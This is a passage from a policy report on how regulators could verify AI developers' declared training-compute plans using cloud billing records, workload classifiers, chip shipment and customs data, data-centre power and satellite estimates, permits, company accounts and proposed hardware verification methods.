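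### The example plan as a cloud record

The plan for 100,000 accelerators over 100 days comes to 240 million chip-hours. If the chips are GB200s at 16 bits, they could perform at most 2.2×10²⁷ FLOP in that time, and the planned 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP is based on 40% utilisation.

Suppose the developer had told the regulator only the total compute. Utilisation could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so a run of 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP would fit any reservation between 160 million and 480 million chip-hours. The developer could reserve twice the hours it needed and attribute the difference to low utilisation. If the plan also lists the chips and dates, the regulator can compare them with the contract without guessing at utilisation.

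Larger understatements would be visible even from the total. A declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 5% of the computing capacity under this contract. The developer would have to say what the rest of the chips' time was for, and its answer could later be checked against the provider's usage records.

A regulator should ask for chip-hours rather than the bill, which is a poorer check because it also depends on the hourly price. For a run of 240 million chip-hours, each extra dollar per hour adds $240 million to the cost. At $1.80 per hour, the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 for the older H100, the run would cost $432 million, though that price is probably too low for the faster GB200s. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices usage, so an outsider who learned that a developer had paid $720 million could not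 tell whether it had bought 240 million hours at $3 or 360 million at $2.

Once training starts, the provider can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements. Accelerators have counters that record the instructions they execute, and memory traffic gives another estimate. These figures are an upper bound on the compute used to train a model, because some of the operations may not have contributed to it.

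### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an audit of these records could work. Their audit is designed for a case where the US lets a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it limits the compute it supplies to certain customers. The audit would check compliance by measuring the compute each customer received, which is also what a regulator needs to check a plan.

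The cloud provider does most of the work:

1. It collects its logs of which machines it allocated to whom, along with billing or usage records and, where available, measurements of utilisation or power.
2. For each customer, it applies the same hardware-based formula as the European Commission: accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time. If the provider has not measured utilisation, it can assume a default value or estimate the compute from power use.
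3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the sum against the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports the totals and the supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, or to an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald think this audit could be running in about a year, with BIS checking the reports itself. To use outside auditors instead, BIS would have to set up a system for accrediting them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning it gives real assurance but a sophisticated company could evade it. The rating is their own judgment, because nobody has tried the method on export controls. They also concede that most of their proposals depend to some degree on documents that the regulated company supplies and could falsify.

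Reports twice a year would be too slow for checking plans. If the example run started on 1 November and the reporting period ended on 31 December, the first report would cover 146 million of the 240 million chip-hours and could not arrive before January. The regulator would have to wait until the summer for the rest. The audit would be more useful if providers reported monthly for the few customers with very large clusters and included future reservations as well as past use. Including reservations would matter more because the regulator could compare them with the plan before the run.

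### Can a provider recognise training?

A contract gives the size of a customer's cluster but not how the customer will use it. Researchers have therefore built *workload classifiers*, programs that infer the type of work from measurements such as power draw and memory use.

The accuracy figure most often quoted for these classifiers, 95%, comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well classifiers could identify which kind of neural network was running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports it as their accuracy in identifying AI training. The experiment used 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster at MIT, all of them deep learning. It included no scientific simulations or chatbots serving customers, so the result doesn't show how often a classifier would mistake those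 for training.

The conditions were also far from those of a frontier data centre. The cluster had 224 machines with two V100 accelerators each, or 448 in all (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*). The example run would use more than 200 times as many accelerators, of a much newer type. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, using common designs. The jobs were mostly image-recognition networks, with some small language models and networks for molecules and other graphs. Weiss and colleagues also split their data by individual chip recording (19,481 in all). Many jobs used several chips, so recordings from one job could end up in both the training data and the test data, which would make the test easier.

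*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a better test of what regulators care about, which is whether training can be distinguished from other work. The study covered 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other work, including scientific computing and video processing, on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Using nine readings that the chips already provide once a second, a classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It did almost as well or better on a chip model that was missing from its training data, which is encouraging for regulators because new hardware arrives every year or two. Accuracy was much lower on some disguised workloads of kinds that were not in the training data.

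However, their largest machines had eight chips. The classifier also needs accurate readings, which a company could falsify on machines it controls unless the hardware prevented it. Measuring power from outside would avoid that problem. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% accuracy from the power draw of a single H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data centre, but uses modelled rather than recorded power data.

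None of these results shows how well a classifier would work on 100,000 chips. Size might make classification easier, since a large run keeps its chips steadily busy, produces regular patterns of traffic between them and exchanges little data with the internet. Rahman and Tajdari found that runs spread over several chips were harder to disguise than runs on one. But frontier developers might be harder to monitor because they use their own software and change it often, and because reinforcement learning mixes training with a lot of inference.

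Errors also add up when a provider checks many customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3% of non-training samples as training, so a provider that checked 1,000 of them would get about 30 false alarms. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. They suggest looking only at customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, asking what they plan to do, and using a classifier to check the answer. Staff would investigate doubtful cases.

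That procedure suits compute plans well. A developer that has filed a plan has already said it will train a model, so the classifier would only need to estimate how much of the cluster's time went to training. Before the run, the regulator could also compare the plan with the customer's statement to its provider.

More detailed checks, such as confirming whether a run used a particular dataset, would currently require access to the customer's code or data. *Confidential computing* may remove that need. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that can prove selected facts about the software running on them while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully validated these methods for this purpose.

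### Know-your-customer duties

Adding up a developer's compute requires knowing which customers belong to that developer. If the example developer rented 25,000 chips through each of four subsidiaries, the provider might see four medium-sized customers instead of the one large customer the regulator expected.

Banks have faced this problem for decades, and governments require them to identify their clients. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI hardware. The scheme would apply to customers whose total operations exceed a threshold, and a provider can work out that total from the chip-hours it bills. Providers would verify those customers' identities, keep records, look for signs of fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.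 As Ansari describes the proposal, a provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approached the threshold.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. They thought it might also be desirable for the duties to cover technology companies that use their own data centres, but that this needed more study.

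The US government took up part of the idea. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and in early 2024 the department proposed rules to do so. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who used no AI chips. Critics said these checks would do little against cyberattacks, threaten privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage.

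President Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the AI reports. Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, US export rules still did not directly cover renting chips over the internet. An American company may still need a licence to help train a model if it knows the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a customer based in a country under a US arms embargo. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced chips more generally where national security or foreign policy is at stake.

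Even the original proposal would have been little help in checking American developers' plans, because it covered only foreign customers. Commerce expected domestic companies to report their own training runs. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the duties to domestic customers so that the government could compare the two sets of records. A compute-plan rule would require the same comparison.

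### Chip sales and imports

A chip has to reach a data centre before anyone can train a model on it, so shipment records can also test a plan in advance. If suppliers have delivered only 40,000 GB200s to a provider by late October, a developer using that provider will not start a run on 100,000 of them on 1 November. The chip designer, the server builder and the provider would all know this, but none of them normally publishes deliveries to a particular customer, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

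The most detailed public figures on chip shipments come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which combines earnings reports, analysts' estimates and media reports to estimate how many accelerators each major designer has sold. For NVIDIA and AMD, Epoch AI divides the companies' reported revenue among their chip models, then uses prices to convert it into numbers of chips. In a hypothetical case, revenue of $12 billion from one model would mean 400,000 chips at $30,000 each but only 300,000 at $40,000.

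Epoch AI warns that its estimates of chip sales often carry significant uncertainty because companies rarely disclose exact figures, though NVIDIA has disclosed more than the others. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity the estimated sales would have required and compares these amounts with outside estimates of supply. A sales estimate that implied more memory than the industry could have produced would be wrong.

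The world's total AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

These totals are too coarse to confirm a single plan. The 100,000 GB200s in the example are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or less than 2% of the January total, so an error of a few per cent in the estimate would hide them. The estimates can, however, show whether a very large plan is feasible. If five developers filed plans for next year that together needed more chips than the industry was likely to deliver, at least one of them would be too optimistic or would be counting on hardware already promised to someone else.

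Custom chips make the counting harder. Google designs its own accelerators, TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom produces them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, to two million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. Someone who counted only chips would have missed much of the growth. A regulator therefore needs shipment records that give the model of each chip as well as the number shipped.

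Assigning the chips to companies adds more uncertainty. NVIDIA often discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI uses this to estimate how many chips those companies own. To do so, it has to interpret NVIDIA's terms, taking "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. A regulator also needs to know who uses the chips, because most frontier developers do not own the ones they use, according to Epoch AI.

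Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a tool that uses customs records to estimate which countries AI chips have gone to. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

Customs figures can undercount chip imports because many chips cross borders inside finished equipment, which customs forms record as something else. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that the US would have to import about 15% of the world's chips of all kinds to account for the quarter it is thought to use, yet the US reports only 3% of world chip imports. Accelerators often arrive inside servers, so a count of imports under "chips" alone would miss those. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on computing systems as a lower bound because little information is public.

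Because of smuggling and resale, a chip's first buyer may not be its final user. NVIDIA sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a large network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under US law, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. Following every chip through that network would be impractical.

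Epoch AI estimates how many chips people have smuggled into China, largely from public indictments and journalism. Its figure is somewhat higher than those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, although the ranges overlap. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that detailed data are difficult to collect under existing laws. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow. A Chinese developer could train a model in a foreign data centre, and the compute would appear under that country in the import data.

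Physical inspection can help, but inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that people connected to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers in place of equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of chips and their owners, so that officials could pick chips at random and ask for them to be sent in within a day or two.

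Another method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. NVIDIA is working on a version. A bill to require location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Such a system could confirm that a planned cluster exists where the developer says, but it would not reveal who was using it.

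### Independence of the records

These records are most useful when the developer and the record-keeper have separate interests, which they often don't. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the customer and the provider may be two departments of one company. An internal log of chip allocation can still be accurate, and an auditor should ask for it, but it is no more independent than the plan. For these companies, better outside evidence comes from suppliers such as Broadcom, which knows how many TPU chips it ships for Google's clusters.

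Other developers rent computing power from cloud providers that have invested in them, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. Such a provider is a separate company with its own accounts and legal duties, and it would risk penalties if it lied to a regulator. But it profits when the developer does well, and it may lose a very large customer if it reports a problem. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by giving providers a fixed list of facts to report, instead of letting them decide what seems suspicious, and by fining a provider for false records even when the developer asked for them.

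Developers also spread their work over several providers. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the example run, each would record only 60 million of the 240 million chip-hours. Ansari identifies this as the main limitation of billing records, which cover only one provider's business and omit data centres that developers own. Avellar and Grunewald think their audits would probably need a system for providers to share information, like the ones banks use against fraud. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on how providers could share such information without breaking antitrust law.

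Adding the providers' reports together can count the same hours twice. If one provider rents chips from another and passes them on to the developer, both may report those hours. To catch this, the regulator would need to know where each cluster is and when the developer used it, as well as how many hours it used. Heim and colleagues also want providers to report how fast a customer uses compute. A customer that trained for a month with each of three providers might stay below a threshold with each, but its rate of use would look like that of a frontier run.

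Reports from the known providers can show that a plan left something out, but even complete reports can't prove that the developer has no other providers. A rule could narrow this gap by requiring the developer to list every provider it used, with a penalty for omissions, and by requiring every large provider to report its biggest customers. To keep a provider hidden, both the developer and that provider would then have to leave it out of their reports.

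The records may also be in another country. If the US has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, then at most 18% has gone to Europe and everywhere else combined. The US share of data centres is smaller. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that the US has 5,427 data centres, or 45% of the world's total, but most data centres are not full of AI chips.

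The European Commission has the strictest notification rule in force, but little of the hardware is in its territory. The AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop models, so the provider of a Texas data centre may have no reason to answer the Commission's questions. The US has most of the hardware but no working system for collecting compute plans. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

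The Commission could work around part of this by making the developer obtain the evidence. A notice under the AI Act might have to include a statement signed by each cloud provider, giving the number and type of chips reserved, the dates and the network layout. A developer that wanted to sell its model in Europe would then have a reason to persuade its American provider to cooperate. The Commission still could not inspect the provider's records without help from US authorities, so it would have to rely on the provider's statement. If the developer owned its data centres, its chip suppliers would have to provide the equivalent statement.

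## Checking a plan against power use, construction and capital spending

A regulator usually needs legal power or a willing provider to see a cloud contract, but a large data centre is visible in satellite images. Its builders also need electricity, permits and billions of dollars, and outsiders can often find records of all three without asking the AI developer. Some of these records appear very early. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first building was working about 16 months after crews began clearing the land, so anyone watching had more than a year's notice of the new capacity.

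### Power as a limit on compute

A site's power supply limits how many chips can run there at once, and therefore how much training compute the site can provide:

C ≤ (P ÷ p) × H × L

- P is the site's *IT power*, the most electricity its computing equipment can draw, in watts.
- p is the IT power needed per accelerator, including its share of the servers and network.
- H and L are the accelerator's peak speed and the length of the run, as in the hardware-based method.

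Abilene provides a good value for p because Crusoe, the company that built the site, disclosed both the power and the number of chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) for each of the eight buildings, or 2.06 kW per chip. The example plan for 100,000 accelerators would therefore need 206 MW, as much as two Abilene buildings, and could use up to 494 GWh in 100 days.

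Those figures leave out cooling, lighting and electrical losses. With these included, each building needs about 147 MW at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, or 2.9 kW per chip. The example run would need 294 MW from the grid or a power plant, and up to 706 GWh over the 100 days. Actual consumption would be lower, because the cooling works hardest only on hot days and the chips do not always draw full power.

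xAI's Grok 4 offers a comparison. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, close to the example's 240 million chip-hours, and 310 GWh of electricity. That comes to 1.26 kWh per chip-hour. A Blackwell chip draws more power than an H100, but it also performs about 2.5 times as many operations.

Any fixed conversion from power to compute goes out of date because chips keep improving. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its power capacity over time, which grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years, while its power grew less than tenfold.

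Companies also quote power either with cooling included or for IT equipment alone. Abilene's power is 1.2 GW including cooling and 824 MW for IT equipment. Dividing 1.2 GW by the 2.06 kW of IT power per chip would give 580,000 chips instead of 400,000.

Suppose an analyst has only satellite images. The analyst estimates 206 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment on two buildings. Assuming Blackwell chips, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a 100-day run, this gives the same 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP as before. Each row of the table adds one uncertainty to those above it.

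| Uncertainty | Lowest FLOP | Highest FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IT power is wrong by up to a factor of 1.4 | 6.2×10²⁶ | 1.2×10²⁷ |
| Utilisation is anywhere from 20% to 60% | 3.1×10²⁶ | 1.8×10²⁷ |
| The run may use 8-bit numbers | 3.1×10²⁶ | 3.6×10²⁷ |
| The chips may be newer, with twice the compute per watt | 3.1×10²⁶ | 7.3×10²⁷ |
| Only half of the site may be training the model | 1.5×10²⁶ | 7.3×10²⁷ |

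The factor of 1.4 is Epoch AI's own error estimate, which it expects to hold 80% of the time. The fourth row comes from comparing Abilene with a newer OpenAI site nearby. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects about 2,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt there, compared with about 1,200 at Abilene.

The final range is nearly 50-fold, though the errors are unlikely to all point in the same direction. If the developer has declared the chip model, the number format and the share of the site it will use in a compute plan, only the uncertainties in the first two rows remain, and the range narrows to about sixfold.

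An electricity meter would give a better figure for power use, but it would not measure useful work. Cooling, networks and idle servers draw power even when the chips do little work. The interface paper *From Chips to Grids* reports that utilisation in clusters shared by several customers is often only 30–40%, and that data centres often leave part of their contracted grid capacity unused.

### Satellite images, permits and company statements

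Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and its own searches of satellite images. Its analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

They then count the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat. From the type of unit and the number and size of its fans, they estimate how much heat each one can remove:

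IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in the building's permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

The method can fail badly if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling units outside, so the method can't be used on it, although such a building can house tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its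 method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. A regulator that wanted its own estimates would have to train people to make them.

Permits can reveal a site's planned size before there is anything to photograph. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists how many it will have and how powerful they are. Some applications include blueprints.

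Permits can also mislead, as they did at Shackelford. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reports that a permit issued in November 2026 allows 2,582 MW of gas engines there, up from 709 MW in the permit it replaced. Epoch AI had estimated that the campus would need about 2 GW including cooling, so a regulator relying on the first permit would have thought the site about a third of its planned size. A regulator relying on the second permit might overestimate the site's size, since a site with its own power plant needs spare engines.

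Company statements are often the most precise evidence, and they sometimes identify who is using a data center. Epoch AI cannot always determine this, because deals between developers and cloud companies are often secret. On an earnings call in September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was trained there (Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes the remark). Outsiders therefore know where the run took place, but not how many of the chips it used or for how long.

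Even the best public tracking is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Smaller sites are the most likely to be missing, and Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies were looking for sites of 20–30 MW because their gigawatt projects were running late. The example plan would fill seven to eleven such sites, none of which would attract much attention.

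### Planned and actual dates

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Data Center Dynamics reported that its first two buildings were expected to have power in the first half of 2025. In March of that year, Crusoe (2025) announced six more buildings, due in mid-2026, for a total of 1.2 GW.

| Buildings | Announced date | When they were ready |
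|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First half of 2025 | September and December 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| 3 and 4 | Mid-2026 | Late May 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026, according to Oracle |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | Early November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate |

The first two buildings were about three and six months late, although having power is an earlier stage than being fully operational. The last two were about four months late if Epoch AI's date is right, but neither Oracle nor Crusoe has confirmed it. By March 2026, Converge Digest was reporting an end-of-2026 target for the full 1.2 GW. The planned capacity did not change, but OpenAI dropped a proposed expansion to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the extra capacity next door.

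Outside observers were too optimistic as well. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's working capacity at 0.6 GW including cooling. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied it was half that, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. The buildings had looked complete from above while work continued inside.

The revised date for buildings 3 and 4 may also have been slightly early. Oracle said it delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, bringing the total to 75% of the site's capacity. If full capacity is 400,000 chips, the site had about 169,000 at the end of May, or 42%. The Next Web reports the same percentage from Oracle's June results. Epoch AI's estimate of four working buildings would require 200,000 chips. A regulator could use the same arithmetic to check a developer's plan, since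 false statements made in different months are hard to keep consistent.

Estimates of how many data centres are late depend on what people count. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, looked at 140 projects that developers planned to finish in 2026 and expected 30–50% of them to slip to 2027 or later because of power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment, according to E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow*. In 2025 the figure was 26%. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, but up to 11 GW of the capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

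SemiAnalysis objects that nearly all of these late projects were speculative. It says developers and landowners announced them, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders, and no careful analyst would have expected them in 2026. This is a good objection if the question is whether the AI industry will get its chips. Sightline's findings partly support it, since Latitude Media reports that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers and that Sightline counted only nine cancellations.

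Sources can disagree about the deadline even for a single site. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, thought about 40% of AI data centre sites might be late, and the companies involved denied it. One of its examples was Shackelford, a 1.4 GW project that Tom's Hardware says was due in full in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI reports that the builder had promised only the first building by then, and projects that the whole campus will be complete at the end of 2028. In April, the builder had no realistic chance of finishing the whole project in 2026, but could still have delivered the first building on time. A compute plan should therefore give a date for each building it relies on, and specify whether the building will be powered, handed over or fully operational by that date.

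Some of the causes are outside any developer's control. Sites can wait a long time to connect to the grid, and Epoch AI reports that at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid the wait. But those plants need permits, and Thomas notes that Texas resumed approving them for data centres in November 2026 after a two-month pause. If a plan depends on a new site, the regulator should ask to see the grid agreement or the permit for an on-site power plant.

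### Company accounts

Publicly traded companies publish quarterly accounts and can face lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors. Oracle's results for June to August 2026 contain several kinds of evidence about its customers' plans.

- **Capital spending.** Oracle spent $28.45 billion, mostly before it could earn anything from the new equipment. After subtracting what customers had paid in advance, the figure was $17.97 billion.
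- **Deliveries.** It handed over 850 MW of capacity with more than 300,000 chips.
- **Order backlog.** Oracle (2026) reports $664 billion of *remaining performance obligations*, which are sales that customers have contracted for but Oracle has not yet delivered.
- **Guidance.** It expected revenue of at least $90 billion for the financial year.
- **Financing.** It raised $20 billion by selling shares, after borrowing $43 billion in the previous financial year.

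The backlog is the closest of these to a compute plan, because it covers future years and comes from signed contracts. If a developer told a regulator that it would rent very little next year while its main supplier's backlog rose by $100 billion, the regulator would have reason to examine the contracts. But the published total combines all of Oracle's customers and does not separate training from inference. Guidance is even weaker evidence, because Oracle warns in its press release that its forward-looking statements may be wrong and disclaims any duty to update them. A compute-plan rule would need to impose that duty.

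Converting spending into compute is difficult even for a company as open as Oracle. Epoch AI uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Oracle does not pay for all of this at every site. At Abilene, it owns the chips, but another company operates the buildings.

An analyst who knew only Oracle's spending might therefore divide $28.45 billion by $38 billion per gigawatt and get 750 MW, or by $26 billion per gigawatt and get 1,090 MW. The $17.97 billion figure would give 470 MW and 690 MW. Oracle actually delivered 850 MW, but part of the quarter's spending was probably for equipment it would deliver later, so none of the four calculations is clearly right.

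The chip generation adds another factor of two to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion for about a million H100-equivalents and that Shackelford will cost $53 billion for 3.6 million. A billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100-equivalents at the first site and 68,000 at the second. When this is combined with the range of 470–1,090 MW, Oracle's spending in one quarter could correspond to anywhere from 580,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The analyst would still have to guess how much of that capacity goes to training.

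Even an accurate cost for a single run can be ambiguous. Two Abilene buildings with 100,000 chips cost about $7.8 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI estimates that owning and operating a 1 GW site costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, 100 days on those chips would cost about $480 million. The first figure is about 16 times the second, and a developer could honestly give either as the computing cost of its new model.

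Private companies do not have to publish accounts like Oracle's, and some of their spending is missing from their suppliers' accounts too. Oracle says most of the growth in its backlog in the first half of 2026 came from large AI contracts in which the customer either paid for the chips in advance or bought them itself and supplied them to Oracle. Chips that a private developer buys itself do not count as Oracle's capital spending, and the developer may not report the purchase publicly. A regulator could ask for the purchase orders, which would also show the chip model and the number of units.

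### Overstated and understated plans

Power, construction and spending records, together with cloud contracts and chip shipments, show how many chips a developer could use, and therefore its maximum computing capacity. They can reveal when a plan is too large for the developer's hardware.

Suppose a developer files a plan for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, entirely in two Abilene-sized buildings. Running at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic, the chips there could perform 2.2×10²⁷ operations in that time. With 8-bit arithmetic the maximum is 4.3×10²⁷, and if the analyst has underestimated the power by a factor of 1.4, it rises to 6×10²⁷. The plan is therefore impossible even on the most generous of these assumptions. If the developer answers that it will also use chips elsewhere, it has to say where, and the regulator can check those sites as well.

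Suppose a developer has all eight buildings, with 400,000 chips. It declares a training run of 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of them and says the other 300,000 will serve customers. It actually intends to train on all 400,000, for a total of 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP. The cooling equipment, permits, cloud contract, chip deliveries and Oracle's accounts would be the same in both cases, so checking them would not show that the declared figure is too low by a factor of four.

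A developer could hide the example run without hiding a building. An analyst who estimated the site's IT power at 824 MW from cooling equipment alone could be off by 330 MW, which is enough for 160,000 more chips, and the example run needs only 100,000.

A regulator should fear an understated plan more than an overstated one. An overstated plan leads officials to prepare for a model that arrives late or is weaker than they expected, which wastes money and might push rival developers or governments to speed up. If the plan is understated, a model much more capable than expected may arrive before anyone has tested for the relevant dangers or warned the people who would have to deal with them. Records of capacity cannot reveal an understated plan, even though developers have more reason to understate than to overstate, since a larger run may bring more duties and scrutiny.

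One partial remedy is to ask for evidence of how the other chips are used. Running 300,000 of them costs about $5 billion a year on Epoch AI's model, so a company that claims to use them for customers should have sales or traffic on a matching scale. Free users and chips kept in reserve for busy hours make the comparison harder, but a developer with $500 million of annual sales and few free users could not plausibly claim to need 300,000 chips for its customers.

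*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more exact method called *compute accounting*. The data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips do, an outsider verifies as many entries as possible, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, 400,000 chips provide 960 million chip-hours in 100 days, and the declared run takes 240 million. If the outsider can confirm that another 600 million went to customers, only 120 million are unexplained. At the same utilisation, these could raise the run's total to at most 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. That is 1.5 times the declared figure, compared with a possible four times before the accounting.

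### Network taps, power sensors and on-chip logs

Compute accounting needs a way to confirm the register's entries without exposing the developer's models and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines three kinds of hardware that could do this.

*Network taps* would copy the data passing between chips so a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. Chips training one model exchange far more data with each other than chips serving separate customers do, so the copied data could help reveal training that a developer left out of its plan. Engineers could add some taps to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

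A verifier would use *analog sensors*, such as power meters inside the data centre, to estimate how much work the chips did in total. The verifier would also re-run a sample of the declared jobs on a separate, trusted cluster and check that all the declared jobs add up to that total. Nobody yet knows how to detect code written to fool such a check, and both sides would have to trust the extra cluster.

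*On-chip logs* from security features built into the accelerators could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These second processors could jointly certify, across a cluster, that training a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. Trying to open an enclosure would erase the secret key that makes its certificates valid.

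Regulators cannot yet rely on any of this. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip companies started in early 2027, enough chips would have it by mid-2032 at the earliest. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, which they think engineers could build and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

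These assessments mostly assume that the cheater is a state with an intelligence service. A company filing a compute plan with its own government has fewer resources and more to lose, so weaker tools may be good enough. For domestic rules where the provider cooperates, Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters already in accelerators. These counters were designed for debugging, however, and would offer the least protection against a provider that wanted to cheat.

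Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method that suits the 300,000 chips. Engineers could divide them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still send text to customers, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train one large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site. The chips could still contribute to the run by generating text for use in training.

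Inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They could interview staff to learn what the chips are doing, and the government could protect employees who report a false plan. Moving 300,000 chips from customers to a training run would take many engineers, any of whom might disclose it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but find their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

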